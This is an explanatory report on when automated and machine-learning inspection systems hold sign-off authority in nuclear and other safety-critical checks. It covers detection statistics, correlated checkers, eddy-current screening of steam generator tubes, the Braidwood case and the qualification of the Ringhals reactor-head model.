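# When an automated system may hold sign-off authority over safety-critical decisions

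## What it means for a machine to sign off

Automated systems now make some safety decisions that people used to make one case at a time. Software examines metal tubes in nuclear power stations, reads medical images and checks orders before they reach a stock exchange. In a few of these settings, nobody reviews the individual case afterwards. AI developers also use language models, known as AI judges, to grade other models in safety tests. How much proof such a system needs depends first on what authority it has.

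Sign-off authority is the power to settle a safety decision so that it takes effect without another party reviewing that case. A system's output is a sign-off if it takes effect when nobody does anything further, and advice if it doesn't, regardless of how accurate it is. If a program marks a weld as sound and the weld goes back into service based on that mark, the program has signed it off. If an inspector reads the mark before deciding, the program has given advice, even if the inspector agrees with it every time.

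Holding this authority is separate from being responsible for the result, so a company can be fully responsible for a decision that nobody in it reviewed. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) writes guidance for nuclear plants on nondestructive testing, which is checking a part for flaws without damaging it, for example with ultrasound. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) leaves the plant operator responsible for the adequacy of an inspection, even when an outside vendor carries it out. Where regulations require approval of the inspection, the regulator must give it, and a certificate for the method is not a substitute. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* likewise keeps responsibility for inspection outcomes with qualified people and organisations.

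### Four uses of machine analysis

Authority can pass from person to machine by degrees. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), also called Recommended Practice 13, lists four uses of a learned model in analysing inspection data. They form a ladder:

1. Independent second check: a person analyses all the data, and the model separately screens the same data.
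2. Aid: a person still analyses all the data, but the model raises an alert wherever it finds a flaw-like pattern.
3. Substitute for part of the human analysis: the person looks only at the areas that the model has marked as suspicious.
4. Full autonomy: the model does the whole analysis, from detecting a flaw to measuring its size.

Authority moves to the model at the third step. Until then, a person has looked at every part of the data. With a substitute, the person can still look at everything but no longer has to, and ENIQ accepts that responsibility for the unmarked areas passes to the model. Suppose a scan covers 1,000 areas and the model marks 40. The inspector studies those 40 and may dismiss most of them as false alarms. The other 960 get no further review, so if one of them contains a crack, nobody later in the process will notice it.

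The same model advises on what it flags and signs off what it passes. Describing such a system as having a "human in the loop" is accurate but not very informative, because the human sees only the cases the model flags. The system saves time because nobody looks at what the model passes, so an operator cannot take back sign-off authority and keep the whole saving.

In practice, a system on one of the lower steps can come to act as if it were on a higher one. ENIQ rejects the argument that, because the ordinary human analysis still takes place, an independent second check needs no qualification (a formal test that a method must pass before its results count). The model's results may sway the analysts, and the check then becomes an aid. The same reasoning applies to an aid. An analyst who has found the alerts reliable may stop looking hard at areas without them, which is an instance of automation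 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have questioned it. The plant would then be using the model as a substitute while its paperwork described an aid. ENIQ concludes that all four uses call for qualification, which for a learned model means testing a frozen version on flaws it has not encountered before.

### Release authority and stop authority

Organisations grant the power to halt an operation much more freely than the power to let it proceed. Under the stop-work policy of Berkeley Lab (2025), a US research laboratory, any worker, regardless of experience, may halt an operation that looks dangerous. Before it restarts, managers must assess the condition, any uncontrolled hazard must be corrected and the correction verified, and the division and the laboratory's safety staff must agree to resume. At SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, every worker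 may also stop work when danger is imminent, but authorisation to proceed typically comes from a supervisor or an area manager.

Protection systems in nuclear plants have long had the authority to shut down a reactor automatically. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), staff check that a protective action will run to completion once it has begun. For restarts, however, NRC's *Issue 75*, which dealt with the lessons of events at the Salem nuclear plant, required plants to have, or to plan, the means to diagnose an unscheduled shutdown first.

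The asymmetry exists because a mistaken stop usually wastes time and money, while a mistaken release can put a cracked part into service. If a machine can only stop things and the rest of the process stays the same, adding it cannot let through anything the process would have caught. Its harmful errors are unnecessary stops. This holds only if people don't become less careful because the machine is there, and if the halted state is itself safe, as it is in a workshop but not for an aircraft in flight.

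A model used as a substitute holds release authority over the areas it passes, but when it flags an area, it can only send that area to a person.

### Misses, false alarms and probability of detection

A yes-or-no check can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a defect, disease or hazard that the system passes as acceptable. A false alarm, which inspectors call a false call, is an acceptable item that the system flags. The table gives invented counts for an inspection of 1,000 items, 100 of them defective.

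| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (hits) | 45 (false alarms) | 135 |
| Passed | 10 (misses) | 855 (correct passes) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the system flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of good cases that it passes, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. Neither figure can be replaced by the other or by overall accuracy. A system that passed every item without examining it would be 90% accurate on this batch but have a sensitivity of zero.

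A buyer of the passed items cares about a different figure, the share of those items that are defective. Of the 865 items passed, 10 are defective, about 1.2%. If only 10 of the original 1,000 items had been defective, the same system would have missed about one, and the share would have fallen to roughly 0.1% even though the system was no better at catching defects. A clean record in service may therefore show only that defects are rare, which is why inspectors test on specimens with known flaws.

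In inspection, sensitivity varies with flaw size, because large cracks are generally easier to find than small ones. Probability of detection (POD) is the chance of finding a flaw of a given kind and size. Engineers summarise it with the "90/95" flaw size, for which they have 95% confidence that the POD is at least 90%. However, ASTM's *E2862-23* (2023), a standard for POD analysis, cautions that detecting one size with a given probability does not guarantee finding a larger flaw.

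A 90% probability of detection (POD) still allows up to one flaw in ten to be missed, and a sign-off on that basis is tolerable partly because safety does not rest on it alone. *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) explains that spacecraft designers plan for missed flaws. Their fracture analysis assumes that a flaw of the standard size is present in the worst place and at the worst angle, and the part must survive anyway. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* makes a similar point about commercial aircraft, where the required probability of catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour and a single inspection may contribute only a factor of ten toward meeting that requirement.

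### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a system finds every flaw in a test. How many flaws must the test contain before anyone may claim 90% detection? If the true chance of finding each flaw is *p*, and the results are independent, the chance of finding all *n* is *pⁿ*. A system that really detects 90% of flaws would find 29 out of 29 with probability

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

which is just under 5%. A system worse than that would manage it less often still. A perfect score on 29 flaws therefore supports a claim of at least 90% detection at 95% confidence. With 28 flaws the figure is about 0.052, which falls just short.

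The general rule for demonstrating a detection rate *p* is to test the smallest number of known flaws, *n*, for which *pⁿ* is no more than 0.05. Demonstrating 99% detection requires finding 299 out of 299, and 99.9% requires 2,995 out of 2,995. Each tenfold cut in the miss rate requires about ten times as many known flaws, all of them found. A test can allow misses if it includes more flaws. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) notes that 45 detections out of 46 support the same claim as 29 out of 29.

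Good systems often fail these tests too. One that detects 95% of flaws has about a 23% chance of finding all 29, and one that detects 99% will still fail about a quarter of the time, which makes it tempting to try again. AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of a handbook on designing structures to tolerate damage, says that an inspector who misses one crack in 29 cannot inspect the same specimens again and count the result as a test on 58. Repeat inspections of one crack are not independent, so the sample size is the number of different cracks.

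The calculation also assumes that every flaw in the group is equally hard to find. Bishop's 1973 study for the Space Shuttle programme, which tested several inspectors on 420 fatigue cracks, violated this assumption by pooling cracks of different sizes to get large enough groups. Parker and colleagues report that the depths in one inspector's group ran from 0.017 to 0.178 inch, so success on deep, easy cracks counted towards a claim about shallow ones. When they reworked the X-ray results, the supposed 90/95 sizes for three of the seven inspectors had 50% confidence or less. The fabricators had also etched every crack with chemicals before the inspections, which made the cracks easier to see on X-rays. NASA's current standard flaw sizes for X-ray and dye-penetrant inspection trace back to this study. They have served many programmes well, but the data did not support the statistical confidence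 claimed for them.

Bishop also included no unflawed specimens, so nobody can calculate the false-call rate. An inspector who reported a crack at every site would have received a perfect score. AFGROW recommends at least twice as many uncracked sites as cracked ones for yes-or-no tests. In the NASA guidebook, Parker and colleagues recommend a false-call rate of no more than 1%, but at only 50% confidence. By the arithmetic above, 69 unflawed sites with no false calls would meet that standard, while 95% confidence would require 299.

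For many real inspections, even 29 flaws of each relevant kind are too many to make. ENIQ accepts that a statistical case for every defect is not always practical and asks instead for a technical justification, a written argument that combines physical reasoning, models, field experience and trials. This is reasonable when engineers understand why a method works. For a learned model, ENIQ expects the justification to rely more on experimental evidence, so the number of flaws tested matters more.

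### When a second checker helps

One way to compensate for an imperfect checker is to add a second and release an item only if both pass it. If each misses 10% of bad cases and their misses are independent, together they will let through 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad cases.

Independence carries the whole of that result. Let the two miss rates be *m₁* and *m₂*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, measured across the bad cases only. Then

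P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ √[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)]

The first term is the joint miss rate for independent checkers, and the second is the extra overlap, which follows from the definition of correlation. When both miss rates equal *m*, the formula reduces to *m²* + *ρm*(1 − *m*). With *m* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%. The second checker catches 45% of what the first let through, where an independent one would have caught 90%. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, to 1.9%. At a correlation of 1 it is 10%, the same as with one checker.

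Adding a second checker tends to increase false alarms, because either checker can stop an item. Two independent checkers, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together flag 9.75% of sound items.

Checkers can make the same error because a flaw is hard for any of them to see, as a crack at an awkward angle may be, or because they share a part. In the 2007 guidance the NRC warned that digital systems with shared databases and equipment can spread one failure across supposedly redundant channels, and that programming errors can defeat redundancy in the hardware. Software failures that do not start in the hardware come from design errors, so unlike random component failures, they will occur in both copies of a program given the same input. The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) keeps the requirement that designers address such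 common-cause failures, but allows methods other than building in diversity.

People's errors can also become correlated with a machine's. An analyst who sees the model's result before forming an opinion is more likely to repeat its misses. This is the practical harm of the blurred second check that ENIQ worried about.

Pairing two checkers does not reduce the number of test cases needed to prove a detection rate, unless the checkers can be assumed to be independent. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that a pair misses no more than 1% of bad cases takes 299 different bad cases, each caught by at least one of the two. A single system must also catch all 299 to support a claim of 99% detection.

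## Steam generator tubes: software in place of human analysts

In a pressurised water reactor, the radioactive water that cools the core flows through thousands of thin metal tubes inside a large vessel called a steam generator, and its heat boils clean water outside the tubes to make steam for the turbine. According to the NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data*, which Argonne National Laboratory completed in 2012 and the regulator published in 2016, the tubes are the thinnest part of the boundary that holds the reactor's coolant. Those in Argonne's test rig are 22 mm across, with walls 1.27 mm thick. If a tube bursts, radioactive water escapes into the steam system, whose pipes lead out of the containment building.

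Plants inspect the tubes during shutdowns, then decide whether to return each one to service or plug it. This final decision is called the tube's disposition. A wrongly accepted tube now has longer to cause harm, because US plants that can justify it may run for up to eight years between inspections, according to EPRI (2025), the electricity industry's research institute.

### What the analysts look at

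Inspectors usually check the full length of a tube with a bobbin probe, a small coil that a machine pulls through the tube. Alternating current in the coil induces circulating currents, called eddy currents, in the tube wall. A crack or thinned patch diverts those currents, which changes the coil's electrical response. The instrument records the change as a signal with a size, in volts, and a phase angle. The phase angle gives a rough idea of how deep the flaw goes and whether it began on the inside or the outside.

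Argonne's bobbin probe took about 15 readings per centimetre at four frequencies. The lowest frequency reacts strongly to the steel supports around the tube and only weakly to flaws in the wall, so it shows where the probe is. Combining two of the higher frequencies cancels most of a support's signal, which makes a crack underneath it easier to see. Bobbin data are quick to collect but coarse, and plants usually recheck suspicious signals with a slower rotating probe.

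Traditionally, a primary and a secondary team analyse the same bobbin data independently, and a resolution analyst settles their disagreements. The teams are a pair of checkers of the kind described in the previous section, but their independence is limited because both read the same recording. Modern Power Systems' *NRC urges review of bobbin coil data* reports that in 2002 both analyses missed several cracks at Comanche Peak 1 in Texas. The NRC said the plant found them "fortuitously", because it had carried out a more thorough examination than usual.

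Plants have used software for this work since the early 1980s. It may replace the primary team, the secondary team or both. It appeals to plants partly because analysts are scarce. Zetec (2016), which sells such software, told customers that there were too few qualified analysts and that inspection schedules were suffering. Framatome (2025) advertises a product that analyses a tube in one or two seconds with about a third of the usual crew, and lists all of EDF's plants in France among its users. These are vendors' claims, but the saving in labour is plausible.

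If software replaces one team, a person on the other team still looks at all the data. If software replaces both, it holds sign-off authority over any section of tube that neither program flags.

### How the software screens a tube

Argonne tested a widely used program from Zetec called Computer Data Screening. It learns nothing from examples. A skilled analyst sets its rules in advance, and the program applies them in a fixed order:

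1. **Locate the supports.** The program compares the low-frequency signal with a table of where the supports and tube ends should be, because different rules apply in different places. If it cannot find them all, a person analyses the tube.
2. **Filter the data.** Filters suppress background noise and other unwanted signals.
3. **Apply a voltage threshold.** The program keeps signals above a set size and drops the rest. Argonne started at 0.3 volts for the free span, the stretches of tube between supports.
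4. **Classify what remains.** A signal counts as a flaw only if its voltage, phase angle and estimated depth all fall within set ranges.
5. **Report.** The program lists each surviving signal with its location, size and type. A tube with no such signals gets a code for no degradation.

An analyst can apply several setups, each with its own threshold and rules, to the same stretch of tube. The program reports a signal if it passes every rule in at least one setup. Adding setups therefore increases both the number of flaws caught and the number of false alarms, while adding rules to a setup reduces both.

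Human analysts can report any signal that looks like a flaw, however low its voltage. The program discards any signal below its voltage threshold before checking anything else about it. Argonne warns that software can therefore miss signals that a person would see on the screen.

### What the software has to prove

The detailed rules come from the industry. Every US utility has adopted a common steam generator programme, detailed in EPRI's guidelines (EPRI slides, 2025). Revision 7 of those guidelines, current when Argonne did its work, set two tests for automated analysis.

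The vendor usually takes the first, generic test, which uses an industry database of known kinds of damage. According to the NRC study, passing requires a probability of detection of at least 80%, at 90% confidence, for every category of flaw in the database. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a perfect score on 11 flaws in a category would be enough. The testers record false alarms, but these don't affect the result.

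The second test, which is specific to the site, uses signals from the plant's own steam generators and kinds of damage that similar plants have experienced. Here the plant may take false alarms into account. NEI's *NRC/Industry Update* (2010), slides that the US nuclear industry presented to the regulator, adds conditions. The software must take the site test without an analyst deleting, adding or changing any result. The plant may then use the software only in the mode in which it passed, so a program that qualified with an analyst reviewing its work as it ran could not later run by itself. Plants must also control revisions to the rules. In the practice Argonne describes, a second qualified analyst must review and approve each change.

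If software replaces both teams, Revision 7 calls for two independent systems. Buying from two vendors does not guarantee independence, because their products may use similar detection methods. If the systems are not independent, people must review the data. Independence matters a great deal at an 80% pass mark, because two programs that each miss 20% of flaws would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but 12% if the correlation between their misses were 0.5. The guidelines also recommend that at least one human team review how the software has characterised the signals it reports.

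It is unclear whether the current guidelines keep these terms. In October 2025, EPRI (2025) sent Revision 9 to the NRC and asked it to withhold the document from the public. The NRC's *Submittal of Report Pressurized Water Reactor Steam Generator Examination Guidelines* (2025) lists it as received for information. The pages on automated analysis were already blank in the public draft of Revision 7, EPRI's *Pressurized Water Reactor Steam Generator Examination Guidelines* (2006). That draft makes the licensee ultimately responsible for the quality and accuracy of the inspection, whether people or software analysed the data.

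Framatome's description of its product hints that the independence rule has changed. Framatome says the product complies with Revision 8 as a "single integrated" system with multiple algorithms. This suggests that Revision 8 accepts several algorithms inside one product where Revision 7 called for two separate systems. If so, the algorithms may share a point of failure, such as the code that locates the supports.

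### Argonne's mock-up study

Argonne had a bundle of 400 tubes, each made of nine short sections, that imitated the inside of a steam generator. The lowest level represented the tubesheet, the thick plate that anchors the tubes. Of the other levels, three represented support plates and five represented free span. The inventory lists 311 flaws, about half of them deeper than 80% of the wall thickness. Most were cracks grown in the laboratory, and a group of experts from the industry, Argonne and the regulator checked that their signals resembled those from real plants.

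Eleven teams of human analysts had already analysed data from the same bundle in the NRC's *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin* (2009). Each team had a primary, a secondary and a resolution analyst. Their results gave Argonne a baseline for the software.

Argonne's staff tuned the program on 25 tubes over several rounds, lowering thresholds where it missed flaws and adding setups. Zetec advised them at a two-day workshop. The staff then ran the program on the whole bundle, including those 25 tubes, which gave it a modest advantage.

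At the support plates, the program missed 12 flaws when it used several setups and 23 when it used one. Nearly all the extra misses were at dented supports, where the dent's signal hides the crack's. Using several setups also raised the number of false alarms from 49 to 93, about four more for each additional flaw caught. With several setups, the program's probability of detection, plotted against flaw depth, was above those of the human teams and a single expert analyst; with one setup, it was below both. These differences were small compared with the spread among the human teams.

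In the free span, both configurations detected more than the combined human teams and came close to the expert, who had not worked fully blind. The second configuration detected only slightly more than the first but produced more than twice as many false alarms. The table compares false alarms with those of the human teams.

| Region | Software configuration | False alarms | Per 100 tube sections | Human teams' rate |
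|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support plates | Several setups | 93 | about 8 | about 2% |
| Support plates | One setup | 49 | about 4 | about 2% |
| Free span | Two setups | 175 | about 9 | 0.1% |
| Free span | One setup | 81 | about 4 | 0.1% |

The false-alarm rates per 100 sections are based on 1,200 sections at support plates and 2,000 in the free span. They are rough because Argonne counted repeated calls on the same spot separately, and because some of the free-span alarms came from magnetic markers near the tube ends that a real steam generator would not have. But the gap in the free span is so wide that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

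Argonne concluded that automated screening can match or beat manual analysis if the plant tolerates more false alarms. But an analyst who flagged signals as freely as the software did would probably find more flaws too, so the study does not show that the software was better at telling flaws from noise. The fitted detection curves also used a fixed false-alarm rate taken from the human results, although the software's rate was higher.

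Near the top of the tubesheet, the program found nearly all the significant flaws but also flagged more than 30% of the sound sections. Argonne gave up on screening inside the tubesheet. The poor results were mostly due to noise in the data, caused by the machine shop's expansion of the tubes. Inspectors do not generally rely on bobbin probes in that region anyway.

Small changes to the settings also affected detection, which fell measurably when Argonne raised the free-span classification thresholds by 0.1 volts in one setup and 0.2 volts in the other. It fell again when the program also ignored signals with an estimated depth below 10% of the wall. Analysts make these kinds of adjustments in the field to cope with a noisier steam generator, so a plant can weaken a qualified program without replacing any of its code. That is a good reason to repeat the site test after a change rather than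 rely on a colleague's approval alone.

### Braidwood: two programs and a rejected warning

False alarms also affect the people who handle them. The NRC's *Information Notice 2010-05* (2010) describes a case at Braidwood Unit 1 in Illinois, where the primary and secondary teams each used independent software to screen the data. Human analysts then accepted, rejected or reclassified the signals the software had identified.

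In 2003 the plant found a foreign object among the tubes that it could not remove, so it plugged the tubes around it. The object later seems to have moved and begun to rub against another tube. The primary software flagged a distorted signal there in 2006 and again in 2007, and the analyst rejected it both times. An analyst finally accepted the signal in 2009, and the plant sent in a rotating probe, which measured wear 73% of the way through the tube wall.

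Braidwood's licence conditions required it to plug any tube with a flaw of 40% or more. This tube did not leak when Exelon, the plant's owner, tested it under pressure, and the 73% figure was conservative, since at least one other sizing technique would have given a much smaller depth. But the signal had been about as large in 2007, when the inspection process returned the tube to service, and Exelon concluded that it should have plugged the tube then.

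Exelon blamed this mainly on people not reviewing the distorted signals rigorously enough. The secondary software contributed by failing to flag the distortion in any of the three inspections. It did report a possible loose part at the same spot in 2006, but an analyst rejected that too. So the programs differed usefully, with one repeatedly catching what the other missed, but the benefit was lost when a person overruled the warning.

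The analysts dismissed a correct result from the software, which is the opposite of automation bias. The NRC points out that plants with Braidwood's type of tubing have very little damage and that many of the signals the software picks out may not be flaws. A person who spends an outage rejecting harmless signals can easily reject a real flaw. False alarms don't count in the generic qualification test, so it gives vendors no reason to reduce them.

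The NRC suggests checking the analysts by inserting known flaw signals into the data they review, a technique the industry calls a "Judas" tube. Exelon told analysts to examine all the available frequencies before dismissing a distorted signal near the tubesheet. It also reconsidered the secondary program's rules and added the lessons of the case to the site test for both people and software.

### Damage that the rules do not cover

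Better rules would have helped at Braidwood because wear from a loose part is a known problem. Argonne's main warning is about damage that the software's rules don't cover. The program identifies a flaw by checking whether its signal falls within ranges that analysts set using examples in a database. If a new kind of damage produces a signal outside those ranges, the program will miss it, even if the signal is large.

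The mock-up contained a mild version of the problem. Its flaws included 13 cases of intergranular attack, corrosion that spreads along the boundaries between the metal's grains and gives an unpredictable signal. Nearly all the free-span flaws that the program missed despite a fairly large signal were of this type, and Argonne found no settings that detected it reliably. People also find it hard to recognise in bobbin data. But the program also missed a more ordinary crack, clearly visible on the main channel, only because the phase angle on another channel was out of range.

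Mistakes about location can have the same effect. If a support has shifted, or if someone enters the wrong direction of travel for the probe, the program may apply the rules for one part of the tube to another. It can also miss flaws in gaps between the regions that neighbouring setups cover. The NRC study reports that field experience suggests incomplete coverage as a possible cause of missed flaws, even when the detection rules are well tuned.

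If software replaces only one team, a person may still notice such things, but replacing both teams removes that protection, and a second program may not restore it. Even if the two programs use different algorithms, their rules may be based on the same known kinds of damage, so both could miss a new kind. This weakness would not show up in their detection rates on the qualification database. Argonne therefore advises plants to include some manual analysis, either as part of the process or as oversight of the software, especially when software replaces both teams.

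At Braidwood, people reviewed the signals that the software had picked out, but to find unfamiliar damage, somebody has to look at the original data from tubes that the software has passed. Checking even a sample of those tubes would give the plant some chance of noticing a new problem, if it affected enough tubes to appear in the sample.

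## Reactor head inspections at Ringhals: a learned model that decides what inspectors examine

An analyst writes the rules for eddy current software and can read them later. Developers of a learned model instead give it data from flawed and sound material, and a training program adjusts the model until its outputs match the known answers, without anyone writing the rules. In 2025 the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden used such a model to choose which ultrasonic data its inspectors needed to examine. According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), this was the first use of AI in a nuclear plant to require regulatory approval.

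The inspection covered the upper head of the reactor vessel, a thick steel lid with 60 to 80 openings called penetrations. Metal tubes pass through them so that operators can control the nuclear reaction. Inspectors move an ultrasonic probe over the inside surface of each penetration and record the echoes. One head produces about four miles of data, in which the signs of a problem may take up a quarter of an inch. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, estimated that the analysis takes about 90 minutes per penetration, or 120 hours for a head with 80. Analysts get tired doing this work, which continues in shifts around the clock while the reactor is shut down.

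### Training and early trials

Trueflaw, a Finnish company, developed the model with EPRI. In *Tekoäly helpottaa laatutason tarkastuksia*, Trueflaw's chief executive, Virkkunen (2025), dates the model to 2020 and says that in 2021 it found every flaw in a set of qualification data.

The inspection uses time-of-flight diffraction, in which one transducer sends sound into the metal and another receives it. The tip of a crack scatters some of the sound and leaves an arc in the record. A crack on the inner surface can also disturb the wave that travels directly between the transducers. The model learned to recognise both patterns.

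Real cracks are scarce, so EPRI combined data from retired reactor heads, new heads and practice specimens, then added artificial signals known as virtual flaws. The recorded cracks all ran along the tube, so the model learned about cracks running around it only from virtual flaws. This is a weak point because a crack that goes all the way around could sever the tube.

EPRI's 2022 results show how much the share of flagged data varied:

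| Data | Share flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US plant where several inspections in a row had missed or misread flaws | 13% | Every flawed region flagged |
| New head with 65 penetrations | Under 1% | No flaws to find |
| Working US plant, data from the previous outage | About 5% | Known repaired locations flagged |
| Same plant, current outage, after retraining | About 2% | Same findings as the ordinary inspection |
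| Qualification-type specimens | 13% to 59% | Every flawed region flagged |

The first row is the most impressive, because the model flagged flaws that people had repeatedly failed to identify. The last row is harder to interpret, because a tool that flags up to 59% of the data will catch some flaws by luck. EPRI attributed the high flag rate to the number of flaws in the specimens, and it used more than five times the data that a US procedure qualification requires.

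In the plant trial, EPRI's analysts worked separately from the company doing the official inspection. They analyzed the previous outage's data in four hours, when they would have expected it to take nearly three days. A harmless condition at the ends of the tubes kept triggering flags, so the team retrained the model on site with three files from that outage and checked that detection had not suffered. On the new data, from 78 penetrations, the model reduced the length to examine from 4.4 miles to 463 feet. Only about 13% of its flags had no identifiable cause in the tube.

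The two analyses agreed, but they would also have agreed if both had missed the same crack. A plant also could not retrain the model this way during a qualified inspection, because the qualification would apply only to the frozen version.

### The Swedish qualification

Swedish regulations, as quoted in Vattenfall's *PBM2 edition 6E*, require plants to inspect reactor vessels with qualified systems. An independent body must qualify these systems, and in 2019 Kiwa, an inspection company, described the Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC) as the only such body approved in the country. At Ringhals, SQC qualified the system and the contractor Wesdyne carried out the inspection, according to ASNT, the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. The plant remained legally responsible. *Rapport om samlad strålsäkerhetsvärdering 2026 för Ringhals AB* (2026), a report by the radiation safety authority,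 SSM, says that Swedish law makes the licence holder ultimately responsible for safety.

*Qualification Process* (Hjern, 2022) sets out SQC's general rules, which use different tests for inspection procedures and for the analysts who apply them. The written procedure gets an open test, on specimens whose flaws the participants know about. This test should generally contain at least ten flaws, and the procedure must detect every flaw at or above the target size. Each analyst then takes a blind test. If it has ten or more flaws, the analyst must find at least 80% of them and must not miss any that reach the acceptable crack depth. False alarms may not exceed 20% of the number of relevant flaws, so a ten-flaw test allows two.

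Vattenfall, which owns Ringhals, wanted to shorten its outages and proposed that the model screen all the data before any analyst saw it. Leif Esp, who managed the project for EPRI, told EPRI Journal that this had seemed an aggressive first step. Ringhals had no specimens of its own, so EPRI shipped its American mock-ups to Sweden, where SQC assessed and approved them.

In the blind test, the model had to flag every known flaw before the analysts could look at any data, and it did. The analysts then received the flagged areas, with access to the rest of the data, and every analyst passed. EPRI had proposed a similar sequence in 2022 for analysts who review only flagged areas. Such an analyst cannot find a flaw that the model fails to flag, so the examination has already failed if the model misses one.

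The model therefore had to meet the 100% standard that Sweden applies to procedures, on blind specimens like those used to test people. This is a demanding test, but how much a pass proves depends on the number of flaws, which EPRI Journal does not give. If there were ten, the usual minimum, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the model detects at least about 74% of flaws. The rest of the evidence has to come from the technical justification and the earlier trials.

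It is also unclear how blind the test was, because EPRI helped build the model and supplied the mock-ups. The parties had to keep data from the blind specimens out of the training set, and EPRI Journal does not explain how they did so.

After the model qualified, its developers froze it so that it would always give the same output for the same data. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio of EPRI told the journal that qualification would be impossible if the model kept changing in the field. Under its rules, SQC can also withdraw a certificate if conditions at the plant don't match those of the test, or if the technique turns out to be unable to detect a kind of flaw it was supposed to cover.

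### From checking everything to checking the flags

Ringhals used the system in two consecutive outages in 2025, one at each of its working reactors. Virkkunen dates the first qualified inspection to May, while ASNT gives 3 June. At first the analysts didn't trust the model and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident it wasn't missing anything, and in the second outage the plant relied on the model's flags from the start.

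On ENIQ's ladder, the model went from aiding human analysis to replacing part of it. Ringhals had planned for this change and had the model tested as the first screen.

The days of double-checking probably justified the change less than the analysts felt they did. EPRI Journal mentions no cracks found in either outage. If there were none, the analysts could see that the model handled the plant's data, but they learned nothing about how often it would miss a crack. Even if it had flagged five out of five real cracks, that would show only that it detects at least 55% of cracks, at 95% confidence. The evidence that the model could detect cracks still came almost entirely from the specimens and earlier trials.

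According to ASNT's account, human experts keep the final say, but this holds only for what the model flags. At the 3% average EPRI Journal reports from field trials, they would examine about 630 feet out of four miles. The other 3.9 miles would pass on the model's output unless someone chose to examine them.

### How ENIQ would qualify a learned model

ENIQ does not expect anyone to justify every number inside a model. Its Recommended Practice 13 asks the developer to build the technical justification around three things:

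- **The algorithm.** The description must be detailed enough for assessors to see how the model might fail.
- **The data.** The developer must show that the training examples cover the inspection's target, represent both flaws and sound material, and contain no harmful bias. It must also disclose any simulated or altered data.
- **The performance.** The developer must choose suitable measures, such as probability of detection, and estimate their uncertainty. One way is to train several versions on different parts of the data and see how much the results vary.

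The developer divides its data into a training set, a test set for monitoring progress during training, and a qualification set for measuring final performance. The separation matters because a model can overfit, which means it does well on the examples used in its development but poorly on new ones. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes a particular test can overfit it to that test, even without training on it directly.

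For the practical trials that come next, ENIQ recommends replacing the usual open and blind trials with a single blind one, using data about which the model has had no prior information. Sweden kept both stages. ENIQ suggests including some flaws below the target size, which the model may miss without failing, to show how much margin it has. The trial should also include especially difficult flaws. These are usually flaws that give a poor signal when a person is inspecting, but types that were rare in training may also be difficult for a model. Cracks running around the tube would be an obvious choice for the reactor head model.

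Learning after qualification is outside the document's scope, though ENIQ outlines a way to allow it. The plant would keep using the frozen model while a second copy learned from new inspections. Nobody could use the second copy's results until that copy had qualified as the next version.

The plant's data can still change after the software is frozen. ENIQ proposes monitoring the false-alarm rate for early signs of trouble. Sound areas greatly outnumber flaws, so a model that performs poorly on unfamiliar data will have many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a crack. This fits EPRI's experience at the plant with the 13% flag rate, where most of the data used an inspection set-up that was under-represented in training, and detection held up.

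However, a model can also fail without raising more alarms. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, describe an experimental model trained on saw cuts in a steel plate and then applied to fatigue cracks in a steel pipe. It flagged none of the 480 images, although 128 contained flaws. Its false-alarm rate was zero and its overall accuracy was 73%. A plant should therefore investigate an unusually low flag rate as well as a high one. It could also test the model by inserting virtual flaws into its current data, much as the NRC suggests doing to test human analysts.

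### Independent tests on weld mock-ups

The same slides describe a test that PNNL ran for the NRC on another Trueflaw model, which looks for flaws in dissimilar metal welds. These welds join parts made of different metals and are difficult to inspect because analysts must review data from many beam angles. According to Virkkunen's slides, Trueflaw's model for these welds had succeeded on qualification data by 2022 and went through a US field trial in 2023.

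PNNL scanned its own mock-ups, most of them pipe-to-nozzle joints 12 to 14 inches across. The flaws were mainly fatigue cracks running around the pipe, with a few machined notches. PNNL collected its data by the same procedure Trueflaw had used for the training data, so the conditions were favourable to the model. A senior inspector then compared the model's output with the known flaws.

The version that PNNL received in April 2025 detected 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 37 out of 40. The 95% confidence bounds ran from about 81% to 99%. PNNL put the false-call probability at 44%, but the share of the model's reports that were wrong was higher, at 56%. This follows from the precision of 0.44 that PNNL gives, meaning that 44% of the reports it counted were real flaws. With 37 detections, that implies about 47 false alarms.

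PNNL did not count repeated reports of one flaw as false alarms. In one example the model produced six reports for two flaws, and the inspector accepted two and rejected four. Such repeats would not cause a cracked weld to be returned to service, but an analyst would have to review them.

A newer version, which the slides date to June, found all the flaws but raised more false alarms. Elen's later poster, *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, reports the same result but dates that version to July, and it still lists the high false-alarm rate as a limitation. Neither document gives the number of false alarms, so the new model may be better at recognising flaws or may just flag more of everything.

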